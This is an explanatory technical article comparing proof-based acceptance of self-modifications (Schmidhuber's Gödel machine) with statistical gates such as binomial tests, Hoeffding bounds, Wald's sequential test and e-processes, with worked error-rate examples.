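# Statistical acceptance criteria as a substitute for proofs of improvement

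## What does it mean to accept a change by proof or by test?

Statistical acceptance criteria are rules that let a self-modifying system decide from test results which modifications to keep. An older and stricter approach is to keep a modification only after proving mathematically that it is useful. The choice between them matters most for recursive self-improvement, in which a system's changes to itself also affect how it makes later changes. Not all continuing improvement is recursive. Liu, Feng and colleagues (2026) point out in *What Improves, Who Drives It* that a fixed update procedure can keep producing better agents without becoming any better at producing them.

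The best-known example of the proof requirement is the Gödel machine, which Schmidhuber described in *Gödel Machines* (2003) as a program that may rewrite any part of its own code, but only after proving from a set of axioms that the rewrite is useful. Systems that people have built work differently, including the Darwin Gödel Machine, a coding agent that edits its own code. In *Darwin Gödel Machine* (2025), Zhang, Hu and colleagues say that proving most changes beneficial is impossible in practice, and they use benchmark scores instead. Over 80 rounds of self-modification, the agent's score on SWE-bench, a set of programming tasks in existing code repositories, rose from 20% to 50%.

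### The loop

The incumbent is the version of the system now in use. A proposer generates a modified version, the candidate, and a gate accepts or rejects it. If the gate accepts the candidate, it becomes the new incumbent. Otherwise, the current incumbent stays.

*A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses* (Cai, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studies this loop for an agent's harness, which is the prompts, tools and code around a fixed language model. The current agent generates modifications from the tasks it failed, and the gate tests the resulting candidates on a validation set. Whichever agent is kept then serves users and writes the next modifications, so a bad acceptance harms both users and later proposals.

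It is useful to distinguish the proposer from the gate because they fail in different ways. With a good gate, a weak proposer mostly wastes computing time, but a weak gate can let a strong proposer make the system worse while the system's recorded scores go up.

Researchers have nonetheless put most of their effort into proposers. *PACE* (ZayxShawn, 2026) describes the greedy gate as a near-universal rule that scores both versions on a small held-out set (test tasks not used to produce the candidate) and keeps the candidate if its score is higher. The Darwin Gödel Machine uses a looser rule. It archives every new agent that compiles and can still edit code, and uses the scores to choose which agents to modify next.

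### True score and measured score

A gate can be right or wrong only relative to some measure of "better". *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,250 papers, defines self-improvement as getting better according to some evaluator. It ranks evaluators from formal verifiers at the top to a system's self-assessment at the bottom, and observes that demonstrated self-improvement is stronger when the evaluator ranks higher. This is a pattern across the literature, not a controlled comparison, but it gives some reason to think that the gate matters as much as the proposer.

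For a statistical gate the measure is usually an average. Fix a population of tasks, with a probability distribution $P$ over them, and a rule $r$ that scores a system's result on each task between 0 and 1. The true expected score of a system $s$ is

$$U(s) = \mathbb{E}_{Z \sim P}[r(s,Z)],$$

the average over tasks $Z$ drawn from $P$ and over any randomness in the system's own behaviour. The effect size is $U(c) - U(s)$, the true difference between candidate $c$ and incumbent $s$. Wu, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Gödel Machines*, whose notation this is, count an acceptance as false whenever the difference is zero or negative. A false acceptance is harmful only if the difference is strictly negative. Many false acceptances are merely useless, so a high rate of them need not mean that the system is getting worse.

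Applying the definition also requires deciding whether the system is adopting a trained model or a training procedure, a distinction made by Wu and colleagues. Testing one finished model on fresh examples can show that this model is better, but it doesn't show whether the same procedure would produce another good model if run again with different random numbers.

Nobody can observe $U$ directly, so the gate uses the measured score, which is the average over the tasks it ran. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the questions in a benchmark as a random draw from an unseen and infinite "super-population" of questions. The measured score estimates the mean score over that population, with some random error.

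*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) distinguishes two sources of chance in test results, data noise and prediction noise. Data noise comes from which tasks happened to be in the test. Suppose model A answers 50 of 100 true-or-false questions correctly and model B answers 52. The number correct varies with a standard deviation of about 5 from one draw of questions to another, so a gap of 2 could easily arise by chance, even if each model always gives the same answer to the same question. Prediction noise comes from a model giving different answers to the same question, as language models usually do. According to *evalci* (2026), a description of a software library for comparing evaluations, the scores from two runs of one model can differ by more than the reported gap between two models.

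A paired comparison scores the candidate and the incumbent on the same tasks and uses only the differences, which removes the noise that comes from one of them getting easier tasks. Wang compares this to giving two students the same exam instead of giving one this year's exam and the other last year's. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, Wang estimates that two typical models must differ by 11 percentage points for an unpaired comparison to show a significant difference at the usual 5% level. Pairing lowers this to 8 points, and averaging over repeated answers as well lowers it to 2–4.

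### How often the greedy gate accepts nothing

Suppose a candidate is exactly as good as the incumbent, and the two give different results on 20 of 100 tasks. The 80 tasks on which they agree don't show which is better. On each of the other 20, one system succeeds and the other fails, and because they are equally good, each has a 50% chance of being the one that succeeds.

The greedy gate accepts if the candidate wins at least 11 of the 20. A 10–10 tie has probability

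$$\binom{20}{10} \Big/ 2^{20} = \frac{184{,}756}{1{,}048{,}576} \approx 0.176.$$

The remaining 0.824 splits evenly between the two systems, so the greedy gate accepts this worthless candidate about 41% of the time.

A larger test set makes this slightly worse for candidates that are only as good as the incumbent. With 1,000 tasks and 200 disagreements, ties become rarer (about 5.6%), so the acceptance rate rises to about 47%. More tasks do protect against candidates that are clearly worse than the incumbent, but they don't reduce false acceptances when the true difference is zero and the rule accepts any lead.

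The average also hides regressions. A candidate that wins 11–9 solves two more tasks overall but fails nine that the incumbent solved. Wang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *SAGE*, therefore count wins and regressions separately for each candidate. They note that five wins against three losses is weak evidence, whereas eight against none is strong. A candidate only as good as the incumbent would win at least five of eight such tasks 36% of the time, and all eight only 0.4% of the time.

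### What a test controls

A statistical gate starts from the null hypothesis that the candidate is not better than the incumbent, and accepts the candidate only if its results would be improbable were that hypothesis true. The significance level, alpha, is chosen in advance and is the highest probability of false acceptance that a single test allows. With alpha at 5% and 20 disagreements, the candidate needs at least 15 wins. A candidate that is only as good as the incumbent would reach 15 wins 2.1% of the time. A threshold of 14 wins would accept it 5.8% of the time, which is more than alpha allows.

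A stricter gate misses more real improvements. Now suppose the candidate is truly better and has a 70% chance of winning each disagreement, which makes the effect size eight percentage points. The greedy gate accepts it 95% of the time and the 15-win gate only 42%. The 42% is the 15-win test's power, the probability that it accepts a candidate that is truly better by a given amount. Increasing power at the same alpha requires more data or less noise. In a worked example with invented but reasonable variances, Miller finds that a test needs about 969 questions to detect a three-point difference with 80% power at the 5% level.

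A confidence bound expresses the same uncertainty on the scale of the scores. If the candidate wins 12–8 in the example, its measured gain is four points, but a 95% lower confidence bound on the true gain is about minus three points. The 95% refers to the method, which produces bounds below the true value in about 95% of repeated uses. A gate can require the lower bound to be above zero, which is nearly equivalent to a test.

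These quantities are easy to misread. In *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power*, Greenland, Senn and colleagues (2016) warn that a non-significant result does not show that there is no difference. A rejected candidate may well be an improvement that the test was too small to detect. They also warn against reading an error rate as the probability that a hypothesis is true, a mistake that can have serious consequences when a test decides which changes to accept.

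Suppose 90 of 100 candidates are no better than the incumbent and ten have the eight-point advantage. Each disagrees with the incumbent on 20 tasks. The 15-win gate accepts about two of the 90 and four of the ten, so roughly 30% of its acceptances are false, even though alpha is 5%. The greedy gate accepts about 37 of the 90 and nearly all of the ten, so about 80% of its acceptances are false. How far an accepted change can be trusted therefore depends on how often the proposer produces real improvements, which alpha does not take into account.

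### Proof and test compared

A proof establishes its conclusion for every case its axioms cover, with no error rate. The conclusion may concern an expected value. For example, Schmidhuber's axioms can describe a random environment, and the machine deduces the expectation from them rather than estimating it from a sample. A passed test supports a claim about the average over the sampled population, and the test procedure has a known probability of error. The candidate may still do worse on particular tasks, including rare and important ones, and the result doesn't support conclusions about tasks from other populations.

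*The Self-Improvement Problem* (Moser, Frolov and colleagues, 2026) shows that if candidates can be arbitrary programs, no gate can meet three requirements at once, whether it relies on proofs or tests: always halting, never accepting a non-improvement (soundness) and never rejecting a real improvement (completeness). The argument constructs a candidate that runs the gate on itself, then performs badly if accepted and well if rejected, so either verdict is wrong. The result also holds for randomized gates, even if they are allowed to err up to a third of the time in either direction.

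So every workable gate gives something up. The Gödel machine gives up completeness, since Schmidhuber writes that it "must ignore those self-improvements whose effectiveness it cannot prove". A statistical gate gives up some soundness as well, and alpha sets how much. It also tests the candidate's average score on a stated population rather than whether the candidate is better in general. In return, it needs no mathematical model of how the candidate works. This is a large advantage because, according to Wu and colleagues, the Gödel machine is difficult in practice because the required model and proof are hard to obtain for changes to complex learning systems.

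If only proved changes were safe to keep, recursive self-improvement could proceed only as fast as proofs of usefulness became available, and such proofs are scarce for large learned systems. If passing a suitable test is enough, that scarcity does not limit the process. The Darwin Gödel Machine shows that a system can raise its scores a long way without proofs, but this does not settle whether a test is enough. Zhang and colleagues rely on what they call a key assumption, that better results on coding benchmarks indicate a better ability to self-modify, and measuring coding scores does not test that assumption.

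## What does the Gödel machine's proof requirement guarantee?

A Gödel machine adopts a candidate only after proving that switching now has a higher expected payoff, over the rest of the machine's life, than keeping the incumbent and continuing to look for other changes. This is a stronger requirement than proving that the candidate is better than the incumbent.

### The parts of the machine

Schmidhuber's machine runs in discrete time steps up to a final step $T$, which need not be known in advance. Its initial software has two parts that share the computer. One is an ordinary problem solver, such as an existing reinforcement learning algorithm, which receives inputs and produces actions. The other is a proof searcher, which looks for useful changes to any of the software, including itself.

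A utility function defines what counts as useful. The standard one is

$$u(s, Env) = \mathbb{E}_{\mu}\left[\sum_{\tau = time}^{T} r(\tau) \;\middle|\; s, Env\right].$$

Here $s$ is the machine's internal state, $Env$ is the state of its environment, $r(\tau)$ is the reward it receives at step $\tau$, and $\mu$ is the probability distribution that governs how the environment responds. The formula gives the machine's expected total reward from the present step to the end of its life. This differs from the true expected score $U$, which is an average over one fixed population of tasks. The formula also accounts for the computation the machine uses, including its search for proofs. Schmidhuber allows other utility functions, such as worst-case reward, as long as they can be stated formally.

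The searcher reasons from six groups of axioms that the programmers supply:

- Hardware axioms describe how each step of computation changes the machine's state.
- Initial-state axioms describe the starting software, which contains the axioms themselves. This need not be circular, since a program can contain the means to print its own text.
- Reward axioms attach values and costs to events. In one of Schmidhuber's examples, the total reward rises by 3 whenever two particular input bits both equal 1.
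- Environment axioms describe what the programmers know about how the world responds to the machine's actions.
- Uncertainty axioms supply ordinary arithmetic and probability theory.
- Utility axioms define $u$.

The searcher looks for proofs by running many small programs, which Schmidhuber calls proof techniques. Each builds a proof line by line. The instructions for adding a line permit only an axiom, a valid inference from earlier lines, or an observed fact about the machine's current state, so no invalid step can enter a proof. The state includes the machine's inputs, so a proof can use what the machine has observed as well as what its programmers wrote down.

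### The target theorem

A candidate comes as a program named *switchprog*, which can rewrite the machine's software when it runs. Whether it runs depends on a single bit, *switchbit*, which starts at 0. The machine can set this bit to 1 only after proving a target theorem of the form

$$u[s(t_1) \oplus (switchbit(t_1)=1),\, Env(t_1)] \;>\; u[s(t_1) \oplus (switchbit(t_1)=0),\, Env(t_1)].$$

The symbol $\oplus$ means "with this bit set to this value". In words, the machine's expected utility at time $t_1$ is higher if it switches to the candidate than if it does not.

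An instruction named *check()* examines the last line of the current proof. If that line is a target theorem, *check()* determines whether enough time remains to set the bit before $t_1$, which must lie in the future because checking takes time. If so, it sets the bit, waits until $t_1$ has passed and transfers control to *switchprog*. That program may then replace the problem solver, the proof searcher, the axioms and even *check()*, but not the few parts that the hardware reserves, such as the clock.

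### Why the comparison includes future rewrites

If *switchbit* stays at 0, the machine keeps running its current software, which includes the proof searcher. The expected utility of not switching therefore includes the value of every rewrite the searcher might find later.

Suppose the machine would collect another 100 units of reward if its software never changed again. A candidate rewrite would collect 110 but delete the proof searcher. A gate that compared the candidate only with an unchanging incumbent would accept it. But suppose further searching would probably find better rewrites, making the expected total from continuing 130 after accounting for the resources the search uses. The target theorem for this candidate is then false, because 110 is less than 130. A similar candidate that kept the searcher might obtain both the early gain and the later ones, for a total of 135, which would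 make the theorem true for that candidate.

Schmidhuber's Global Optimality Theorem assumes that the utility function can be stated formally and that the axioms are consistent, meaning that they never lead to a contradiction. Under these assumptions, whenever the machine switches after proving a target theorem, switching has higher utility than waiting for the searcher to produce an alternative. The machine can either run the present *switchprog* or keep searching, and the second option includes every alternative it could find later. If waiting were at least as good, the target theorem would be false, and the machine should not have been able to prove it.

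The Gödel machine's proof guarantees a real improvement only if its axioms describe the environment correctly. Consistent axioms can still be wrong about the environment, in which case the machine can prove a false target theorem. The theorem's "globally optimal" compares a rewrite with what this particular searcher would otherwise go on to achieve, not with the best program that could exist. The theorem also does not guarantee that the machine will ever find a rewrite.

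The guarantee is nonetheless unusually strong for recursive self-improvement. Because $u$ covers the machine's whole future, a proof that a rewrite is useful already accounts for its effect on later rewrites. The machine therefore needs no separate proof that it has become better at improving itself, or at improving its ability to improve.

Comparing two versions' current benchmark scores does not measure this. *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, a study of coding agents that edit their own code, reports a mismatch between an agent's benchmark performance and its potential for further self-improvement. It proposes judging an agent by the combined benchmark scores of its descendants, and shows that, under certain assumptions, knowing the true value of this measure would be enough to simulate a Gödel machine. A real system can only estimate that value from the descendants it has produced so far. The Statistical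 Gödel Machine, which replaces the proof with a statistical test, does not attempt the Gödel machine's comparison, and Wu and colleagues state that their certificate does not establish it.

Schmidhuber argues that testing cannot simply replace proof, because measuring how much reward a behaviour earns over a lifetime takes a lifetime, so the machine could test only one program. His group's earlier success-story algorithm was a practical compromise. It let a learner modify itself, and later undid changes if the learner had not earned reward faster since making them. This accounts for some long-term effects, but only after the learner has adopted the change, and it cannot show what would have happened otherwise.

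### Proofs about chance

A Gödel machine can work in an environment that involves chance, and its environment axioms can leave open which probability distribution is the true one. The axioms might allow every computable distribution or only a much smaller set. In Schmidhuber's example, the machine could prove that after a certain state and input, there will be a step within the next 15,597 at which a particular input pattern appears with probability above 99.8%. The theorem holds for every distribution that the axioms permit.

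The machine has to prove which of the two expected utilities in the target theorem is higher, but it doesn't have to calculate them. For example, if a rewrite doubles the speed of one of the searcher's subroutines and takes negligible time to carry out, it may be easy to prove that the rewrite is worthwhile without knowing its exact value.

Schmidhuber also extends the design to hardware that makes random errors, and suggests that this may be the most realistic version. On such hardware "there is no such thing as a certain theorem", only statements that are true with some probability. A physical Gödel machine would therefore also risk false acceptance, though from faulty computation rather than a small sample of tasks.

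Wu and colleagues point out that the main difficulty is obtaining the model and the proof. Consider a coding agent built on a large language model. The axioms could in principle list the agent's parameters, which are finite and known, but they would also have to describe the tasks that users will bring and how other people's software will respond. Axioms that allow a wide range of possibilities are more likely to be true, but a candidate may be better under some of the allowed distributions and worse under others, in which case no improvement can be proved. Narrower assumptions make proofs easier but are more likely to be false. Even with a good model, proving an improvement requires deriving how a change to a complicated learned system affects all its later behaviour.

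### Where the guarantee runs out

A false axiom can do lasting damage. Schmidhuber describes an environment in which the best policy is to press a lever forever, and a short proof shows that the machine should stop preparing and start pressing. In environments this simple, he notes, the machine may delete most of its software, including the proof searcher. This is harmless if the axioms describe the lever correctly. But if the lever eventually stops giving reward, contrary to the axioms, the machine has deleted the software it needs to find a better policy, even though its proof was valid.

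The utility function needs the same care, because the proof takes it as given. The machine can replace its utility function only if the replacement is provably better according to the old one, so the proof requirement protects the original goal even if it was a bad one.

Other improvements are real but unprovable. Gödel's incompleteness theorem implies that any consistent formal system of the relevant kind that includes basic arithmetic cannot prove some true statements. Moser and colleagues show how this limits a gate that accepts only proved improvements. They give a program a score of 1 if it eventually stops and outputs 1 on a fixed input, and 0 otherwise. Confirming that a candidate improves on an incumbent can then require confirming that the incumbent will run forever. No program can list all the true improvements of this kind, but a program can list everything that a fixed proof checker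 would accept, by going through all possible proofs. So a sound checker must miss infinitely many true improvements, because if it missed only finitely many, adding them to the program's list would make the list complete.

This result does not show how many valuable improvements a machine would miss in practice. Schmidhuber observes that such undecidability results concern infinite domains, whereas a typical Gödel machine deals with a limited number of events in a limited lifetime. Running out of time to find a proof may be the more serious problem for a real machine.

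Schmidhuber's initial searcher gives less time to longer proof techniques, and each extra instruction greatly reduces a technique's share. Suppose there are ten possible instructions and the technique that would find the proof is 20 instructions long. Its share of the search is one part in $10^{20}$. Even if it needs only 1,000 steps to produce the proof, the search could take around $10^{23}$ steps, or about three million years at a billion steps a second. Schmidhuber proves that this method has the best possible order of complexity, but that result ignores constant factors, and here the constant is $10^{20}$. The machine can in principle reduce the delay by rewriting its searcher, but it has to find the first such rewrite with the slow searcher unless the programmers give it a better searcher or add helpful theorems to its axioms.

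### Trusting a successor

Löb's theorem creates a further difficulty when the successor will go on to prove and adopt rewrites of its own. The incumbent cannot foresee each of them, so it needs a general argument that whatever the successor proves will be true. If both use the same proof system, the incumbent must prove within that system that whatever the system proves is true. Löb's theorem states that if a system can prove "if this statement is provable here, then it is true", it can already prove the statement. A system that could prove this conditional for every statement could therefore prove everything, including falsehoods. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff (2013), in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI*, named this the Löbian obstacle, and Fallenstein and Soares (2014), in *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence*, argue that it applies to Gödel machines.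 Each successor could use a weaker proof system than its predecessor, but a machine that starts seven levels up such a hierarchy could then justify only seven rewrites. Fallenstein and Soares also describe an endless sequence of systems, each able to prove that the next one's proofs are correct for a restricted class of statements, but they could not extend their proof to Gödel machines. The obstacle blocks the general argument about a successor's proofs, but not every proof about a rewrite. For example, a rewrite that replaces the whole program with one that only presses a lever doesn't need the general argument, because the new program will not prove anything.

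### Schmidhuber's replies to objections

In the original paper, Schmidhuber answers the objection that the target theorem seems to cover only the first self-change, so later changes might be destructive. He replies that the machine makes the first change only if it is provably useful for all the future self-changes it affects. The theorem does demand this. Fallenstein and Soares's argument is about whether the machine can produce such a proof when its successor will keep proving theorems.

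Another objection is that the machine might adopt a bogus utility function that assigns huge rewards. Schmidhuber answers that the machine must justify any replacement using its present utility function, under which those bogus rewards have no value. He also denies that "no free lunch" theorems make universal problem solvers impossible, because those theorems apply to problems drawn uniformly at random from a finite set.

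He answers the objection that automated theorem proving is too hard by arguing that important proofs, such as that of the four colour theorem, already depend heavily on computers, and that humans face the same fundamental limits as machines. Theorem provers have since improved, which strengthens his reply. A better prover can shorten the search for a proof, but it cannot correct a false description of the environment.

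His answer on undecidability is a less convincing defence of the proof requirement. If no proof of a rewrite's usefulness exists, he writes, "then humans cannot do much either". Humans could not prove that the rewrite is useful, but they could still try it, measure the results and decide to keep it, as engineers routinely do. A system with a statistical gate may therefore be able to make improvements that a Gödel machine cannot.

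### Attempts to build one

In 2006, Schmidhuber acknowledged in *New Millennium AI and the Convergence of History* that practical implementations of the Gödel machine did not yet exist and would probably need a careful choice of axioms and initial proof searcher. His group then worked on building one. Steunebrink and Schmidhuber presented *A Family of Gödel Machine Implementations* in 2011, but in 2013 Steunebrink still described building an actual implementation as ongoing work.

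In the interview *Bas Steunebrink on Self-Reflective Programming* (Muehlhauser, 2013), Steunebrink described the project's progress. He had built Sleight, a programming system in which running code has about 50 million opportunities a second to inspect and modify itself on an ordinary desktop computer. He considered this part of the problem solved. He was still working on giving the program a formal description of how the system executes code, and he named Löb's theorem as a possible hurdle. He also doubted that one could start an "ultimate algorithm" and simply wait. He suggested that growing AI systems might need occasional tests, as children do at school, with corrections where necessary.

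No Gödel machine appears to have carried out a significant rewrite based on a proof. Zhang and colleagues, who built the Darwin Gödel Machine, still called the original a "theoretical idea" in 2025. Zhang, Yuan and Zhang reviewed self-improving systems in *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* (2026) and concluded that practical designs had replaced the Gödel machine's guarantee with statistical approximations. The lack of implementations does not prove that a Gödel machine is impossible to build.

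## How does a statistical test decide on one change?

Where a Gödel machine searches for a proof, a statistical gate does arithmetic on test results. Before it starts, the gate freezes the candidate and the incumbent and chooses alpha. Only then does it draw fresh tasks independently from the population $P$. Each task $Z_i$ gives one paired difference,

$$X_i = r(c,Z_i) - r(s,Z_i),$$

which lies between −1 and 1. Its expected value, $\mu$, is the effect size, and the null hypothesis is that $\mu \le 0$. Statistical tests differ in how they use these differences and in when they let the gate stop collecting them.

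### A bound for any kind of score

Hoeffding's inequality limits how far an average is likely to stray from its expected value. For $n$ independent differences between −1 and 1, with measured average $\bar X$, it states that

$$\Pr(\bar X - \mu \ge t) \le e^{-nt^2/2}.$$

Setting the right-hand side equal to alpha and solving for $t$ gives a rule that Wu and colleagues offer for tests of fixed size. The gate accepts if

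$$\bar X > \sqrt{\frac{2\ln(1/\alpha)}{n}}.$$

If the candidate is no better than the incumbent, $\mu$ is at most zero, so an average above this threshold exceeds $\mu$ by at least the threshold. By the inequality, this happens with probability at most alpha. The guarantee holds for every sample size and every distribution of scores within the range, including scores that give partial credit. It requires that the tasks be independent and the sample size be fixed in advance.

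The drawback is a high threshold. With 100 tasks and alpha at 5%, the candidate must lead by more than 24.5 percentage points. Suppose, as before, that the two versions give different results on 20 of the 100 tasks. A candidate that won all 20 would lead by 20 points, and the gate would reject it, even though a candidate only as good as the incumbent would win all 20 about once in a million tries. The threshold is this high because the formula must also cover the worst case, in which the versions disagree on every task and the average is much noisier.

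The threshold falls to 7.7 points with 1,000 tasks and 2.4 points with 10,000. Changing alpha has less effect, since lowering it from 5% to 0.1% raises the threshold by only about half.

### Counting only the disagreements

If each answer is simply right or wrong, the gate can use the exact paired binomial test. Let $W$ be the number of tasks that only the candidate gets right, $L$ the number that only the incumbent gets right, and $M = W + L$. The test calculates

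$$p = \sum_{j=W}^{M} \binom{M}{j} \Big/ 2^M,$$

the probability of at least $W$ wins in $M$ flips of a fair coin, and accepts if $p \le \alpha$. If there are no disagreements, $p$ is 1.

A fair coin is the right comparison because the effect size equals the probability of a win minus the probability of a loss. If the effect size is zero or negative, the candidate wins each disagreement with probability at most one half. The false acceptance rate is therefore at most alpha however many disagreements occur, and this bound involves no approximation. The test still assumes that the tasks are independent and that their number is fixed in advance.

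This test is much more sensitive than the Hoeffding bound when disagreements are rare. In the 100-task example it accepts at 15 wins out of 20, a lead of 10 points. But $p$ does not measure the size of the improvement. A record of 15 wins and 5 losses gives the same $p$ whether it comes from 100 tasks or 10,000, although the measured gain is 10 points in the first case and 0.1 points in the second.

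The gate also cannot safely count wins when scores are graded. Suppose a candidate scores 0.1 higher than the incumbent on nine of every ten tasks and 1.0 lower on the tenth. It wins 90% of the comparisons, so with enough tasks the binomial test will almost certainly accept it, even though its average score is 0.01 lower. Wu and colleagues similarly warn that clipping or transforming scores can change the sign of the average.

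### Why repeated checking breaks these tests

Checking the results as they arrive and accepting as soon as they are good enough raises the chance of accepting a candidate that is no better than the incumbent. Suppose a gate runs the binomial test after every disagreement and accepts when $p$ first reaches 5% or less. The candidate passes if it wins the first five disagreements, seven of the first eight, nine of the first 11, and so on. A candidate that is only as good as the incumbent has a 9.9% chance of passing within the first 20 disagreements, although each check alone has at most a 5% chance of wrongly accepting it.

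With unlimited data, the chance of a false pass rises to 100%. Once a test has collected a hundred times as much data as it had at an earlier check, the old results make up only 1% of the total. The new average is then almost independent of the old one, so the test has almost a fresh chance of a false pass. This can happen any number of times.

Repeated checking inflates the error rate even at ordinary sample sizes. *Always Valid Inference* (2015), a study of online experiments, finds that continuously checking a standard test raises its error rate to more than twice the stated rate by 10,000 observations. *Anytime-Valid Confidence Sequences in an Enterprise A/B Testing Platform* (2023) reports 10,000 simulated comparisons between two options with the same 10% success rate. The error rate of the repeatedly checked test rose towards 100%, while the error rates of two methods designed for continuous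 monitoring stayed below 5%.

Human researchers often make this mistake. *Game-Theoretic Statistics and Safe Anytime-Valid Inference* (Ramdas, Grünwald and colleagues, 2022) cites an anonymous survey of more than 2,000 psychologists, 56% of whom admitted deciding whether to collect more data after seeing whether their results were significant. An automated gate makes the same mistake if it runs extra tasks only for candidates that narrowly fail.

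### Wald's two thresholds

In the 1940s the statistician Abraham Wald developed the sequential probability ratio test, which decides after each observation whether to continue. It compares two specific hypotheses. For a gate, these might be that the candidate wins 50% of the disagreements and that it wins 75% of them. The test starts with the number 1. After each disagreement, it multiplies the number by the probability of the result under the 75% hypothesis divided by its probability under the 50% hypothesis. A win therefore multiplies the number by 0.75/0.5 = 1.5, and a loss by 0.25/0.5 = 0.5.

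Let $\beta$ be the acceptable probability of rejecting a candidate that really does win 75% of the time. Wald's rule accepts the candidate when the ratio reaches $A$, rejects it when the ratio falls to $B$, and otherwise continues, where

$$A = \frac{1-\beta}{\alpha}, \qquad B = \frac{\beta}{1-\alpha}.$$

With $\alpha$ at 5% and $\beta$ at 20%, $A$ is 16 and $B$ is about 0.21. The test accepts the change after seven straight wins, which bring the likelihood ratio to 17.1, and rejects it after three straight losses, which bring the ratio to 0.125.

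The threshold $A$ limits false acceptances because every sequence of results that leads to acceptance is at least $A$ times as probable under the 75% hypothesis as under the 50% hypothesis. The total probability of acceptance under the 75% hypothesis cannot exceed 1, so under the 50% hypothesis it cannot exceed $1/A$. The same reasoning limits false rejections to $B$. In this example the strict limits are 6.25% and 21%, slightly above the targets, but the two error rates cannot add up to more than the intended 25%. Raising $A$ to 20 gives a strict 5% limit on false acceptance.

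Among tests with the same two error rates, Wald's needs the fewest observations on average when one of its hypotheses is exactly true. A real candidate may fit neither hypothesis. For example, a candidate that wins 60% of disagreements is an improvement, but this test will usually reject it.

### The betting game

An e-process is a running measure of evidence that a gate can check at any time without raising the error rate. In its simplest form it uses the same multiplications as the Wald test above. Imagine a gambler who starts with wealth 1 and, before each disagreement, bets half of it at even odds that the candidate will win. A win multiplies the wealth by 1.5 and a loss by 0.5, so after $W$ wins and $L$ losses it is

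$$E = 1.5^W \times 0.5^L.$$

The gate accepts the change as soon as $E$ reaches $1/\alpha$, which is 20 when alpha is 5%. PACE, a gate described by ZayxShawn, works this way.

Eight straight wins are enough for the gate to accept, because they bring the wealth to 25.6. Twelve wins and three losses bring it to only 16.2, and a thirteenth win raises it to 24.3. The order can matter because the gate stops as soon as the wealth crosses the threshold, so it would already have accepted if eight of the 12 wins had come before any loss. A binomial test planned for exactly 15 disagreements would accept 12 wins and three losses in any order, since its $p$ is 1.8%. The betting test needs more evidence because it can stop at any point.

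The 5% limit follows from Ville's inequality, which *Admissible anytime-valid sequential inference must rely on nonnegative martingales* (2020) traces to Jean Ville's doctoral thesis of 1939. Suppose the candidate is no better than the incumbent, so that its chance $q$ of winning the next disagreement is at most one half, whatever the earlier results were. The average multiplier is then

$$1.5q + 0.5(1-q) = 0.5 + q \le 1.$$

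Expected wealth therefore never rises above 1. Now let the gambler stop betting on first reaching 20, or after $N$ disagreements if that comes sooner. Stopping cannot raise expected wealth above 1 either, because a round without a bet leaves wealth unchanged. Since wealth is never negative,

$$20 \times \Pr(\text{wealth reaches 20 by round } N) \;\le\; \mathbb{E}[\text{wealth on stopping}] \;\le\; 1.$$

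The probability of reaching 20 is thus at most 1/20. This bound holds for any $N$, so it also applies to a test that never ends.

The e-process remains valid under repeated checking because Ville's inequality caps at 5% the probability that the wealth ever reaches 20, however many times the gate checks. The Hoeffding bound limits the probability of a misleading average only at one chosen sample size. The gate can also abandon a candidate at any point, for example because it has run out of tasks, without increasing the risk of false acceptance.

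For graded scores, the game multiplies wealth by $1 + \lambda X_i$, where $X_i$ is the $i$-th score difference and $\lambda$ is the fraction of wealth at stake. A gain of 0.1 with half the wealth at stake multiplies wealth by 1.05. This tests the average difference rather than the number of wins. The same threshold works for other null hypotheses, provided that expected wealth under the null is at most 1 at any stopping time. *Betting on Bets* (2026) uses this condition as its general definition of an e-process.

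### What the freedom to stop costs

Ville's inequality gives an upper limit on the error rate, and the true rate is often lower. *The Exact Ville Identity with Applications to E-Values* (de la Peña, Ly and colleagues, 2026) gives an exact formula for the gap. For a candidate exactly as good as the incumbent, the gap in this game arises because wealth usually overshoots 20 instead of landing on it. The average wealth on acceptance is a little over 24, so the true chance of ever accepting such a candidate is about 4.1%.

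Within 20 disagreements, the betting game has a 2.1% chance of accepting a candidate that is no better, the same as the test that requires 15 wins out of 20. If the candidate has a 70% chance of winning each disagreement, the betting game accepts it 35% of the time and the 15-win test 42%. The betting game has less power, but it can finish after eight disagreements or continue beyond 20 if tasks remain.

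A gate can recover some of the loss by committing to a maximum test length. De la Peña and colleagues show that this commitment permits a lower threshold, though continuing past the maximum may then break the guarantee. With a limit of 20 disagreements, the gate in this example can accept at a wealth of 11.5. It then has a 4.8% chance of accepting a candidate that is only as good as the incumbent and a 50% chance of accepting the 70% candidate.

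The size of the stake also affects which improvements the gate can detect. With half the wealth at stake, wealth tends to grow only if the candidate wins more than about 63% of disagreements. If it wins 60%, wealth eventually shrinks towards zero, even though the candidate is better. The guarantee against false acceptance still holds, but the gate will probably miss the improvement. With smaller stakes, the gate can detect smaller advantages, but it needs more data.

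Wu and colleagues calculated how much this can reduce a test's power for a candidate that wins 55% of comparisons, with at most 512 comparisons and alpha at 5%. A game that stakes one fifth of the wealth and is checked at 32, 128 and 512 comparisons accepts the candidate 28.7% of the time. No valid test on that much data could accept it more than 73.3% of the time, and a binomial test run once on all 512 comparisons comes close to this maximum.

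To avoid guessing the right stake, a tester can divide the initial wealth among several games with different stakes and add up the results. The combined game is still valid because its expected wealth is also at most 1. In this case it did slightly worse, accepting the candidate 25.6% of the time. Counting only the most successful game is not valid, because running several games makes it more likely that one will produce a large number by chance.

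The binomial test is often the better choice for a single decision with a fixed supply of tasks. The e-process is more useful when evaluations are expensive and some candidates are much better than the incumbent, because the gate can accept those candidates quickly.

### Earlier learners that tested their own changes

Self-modifying programs have used statistical tests to decide whether to accept changes since at least 1992. *COMPOSER* (Gratch and DeJong, 1992) describes a planning program that learned rules for narrowing its own search. A rule could make the planner slower, because checking whether the rule applied sometimes took longer than the search it saved. The program therefore measured how much time each proposed rule would have saved on successive problems, without yet letting the rule affect the search. It adopted a rule only when a sequential test found the average saving significantly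 positive.

In one of three test domains, COMPOSER adopted no rules, while three methods without such a statistical test kept a rule that slowed the planner. In the other two domains, COMPOSER found useful rules and produced faster planners than the competing methods did.

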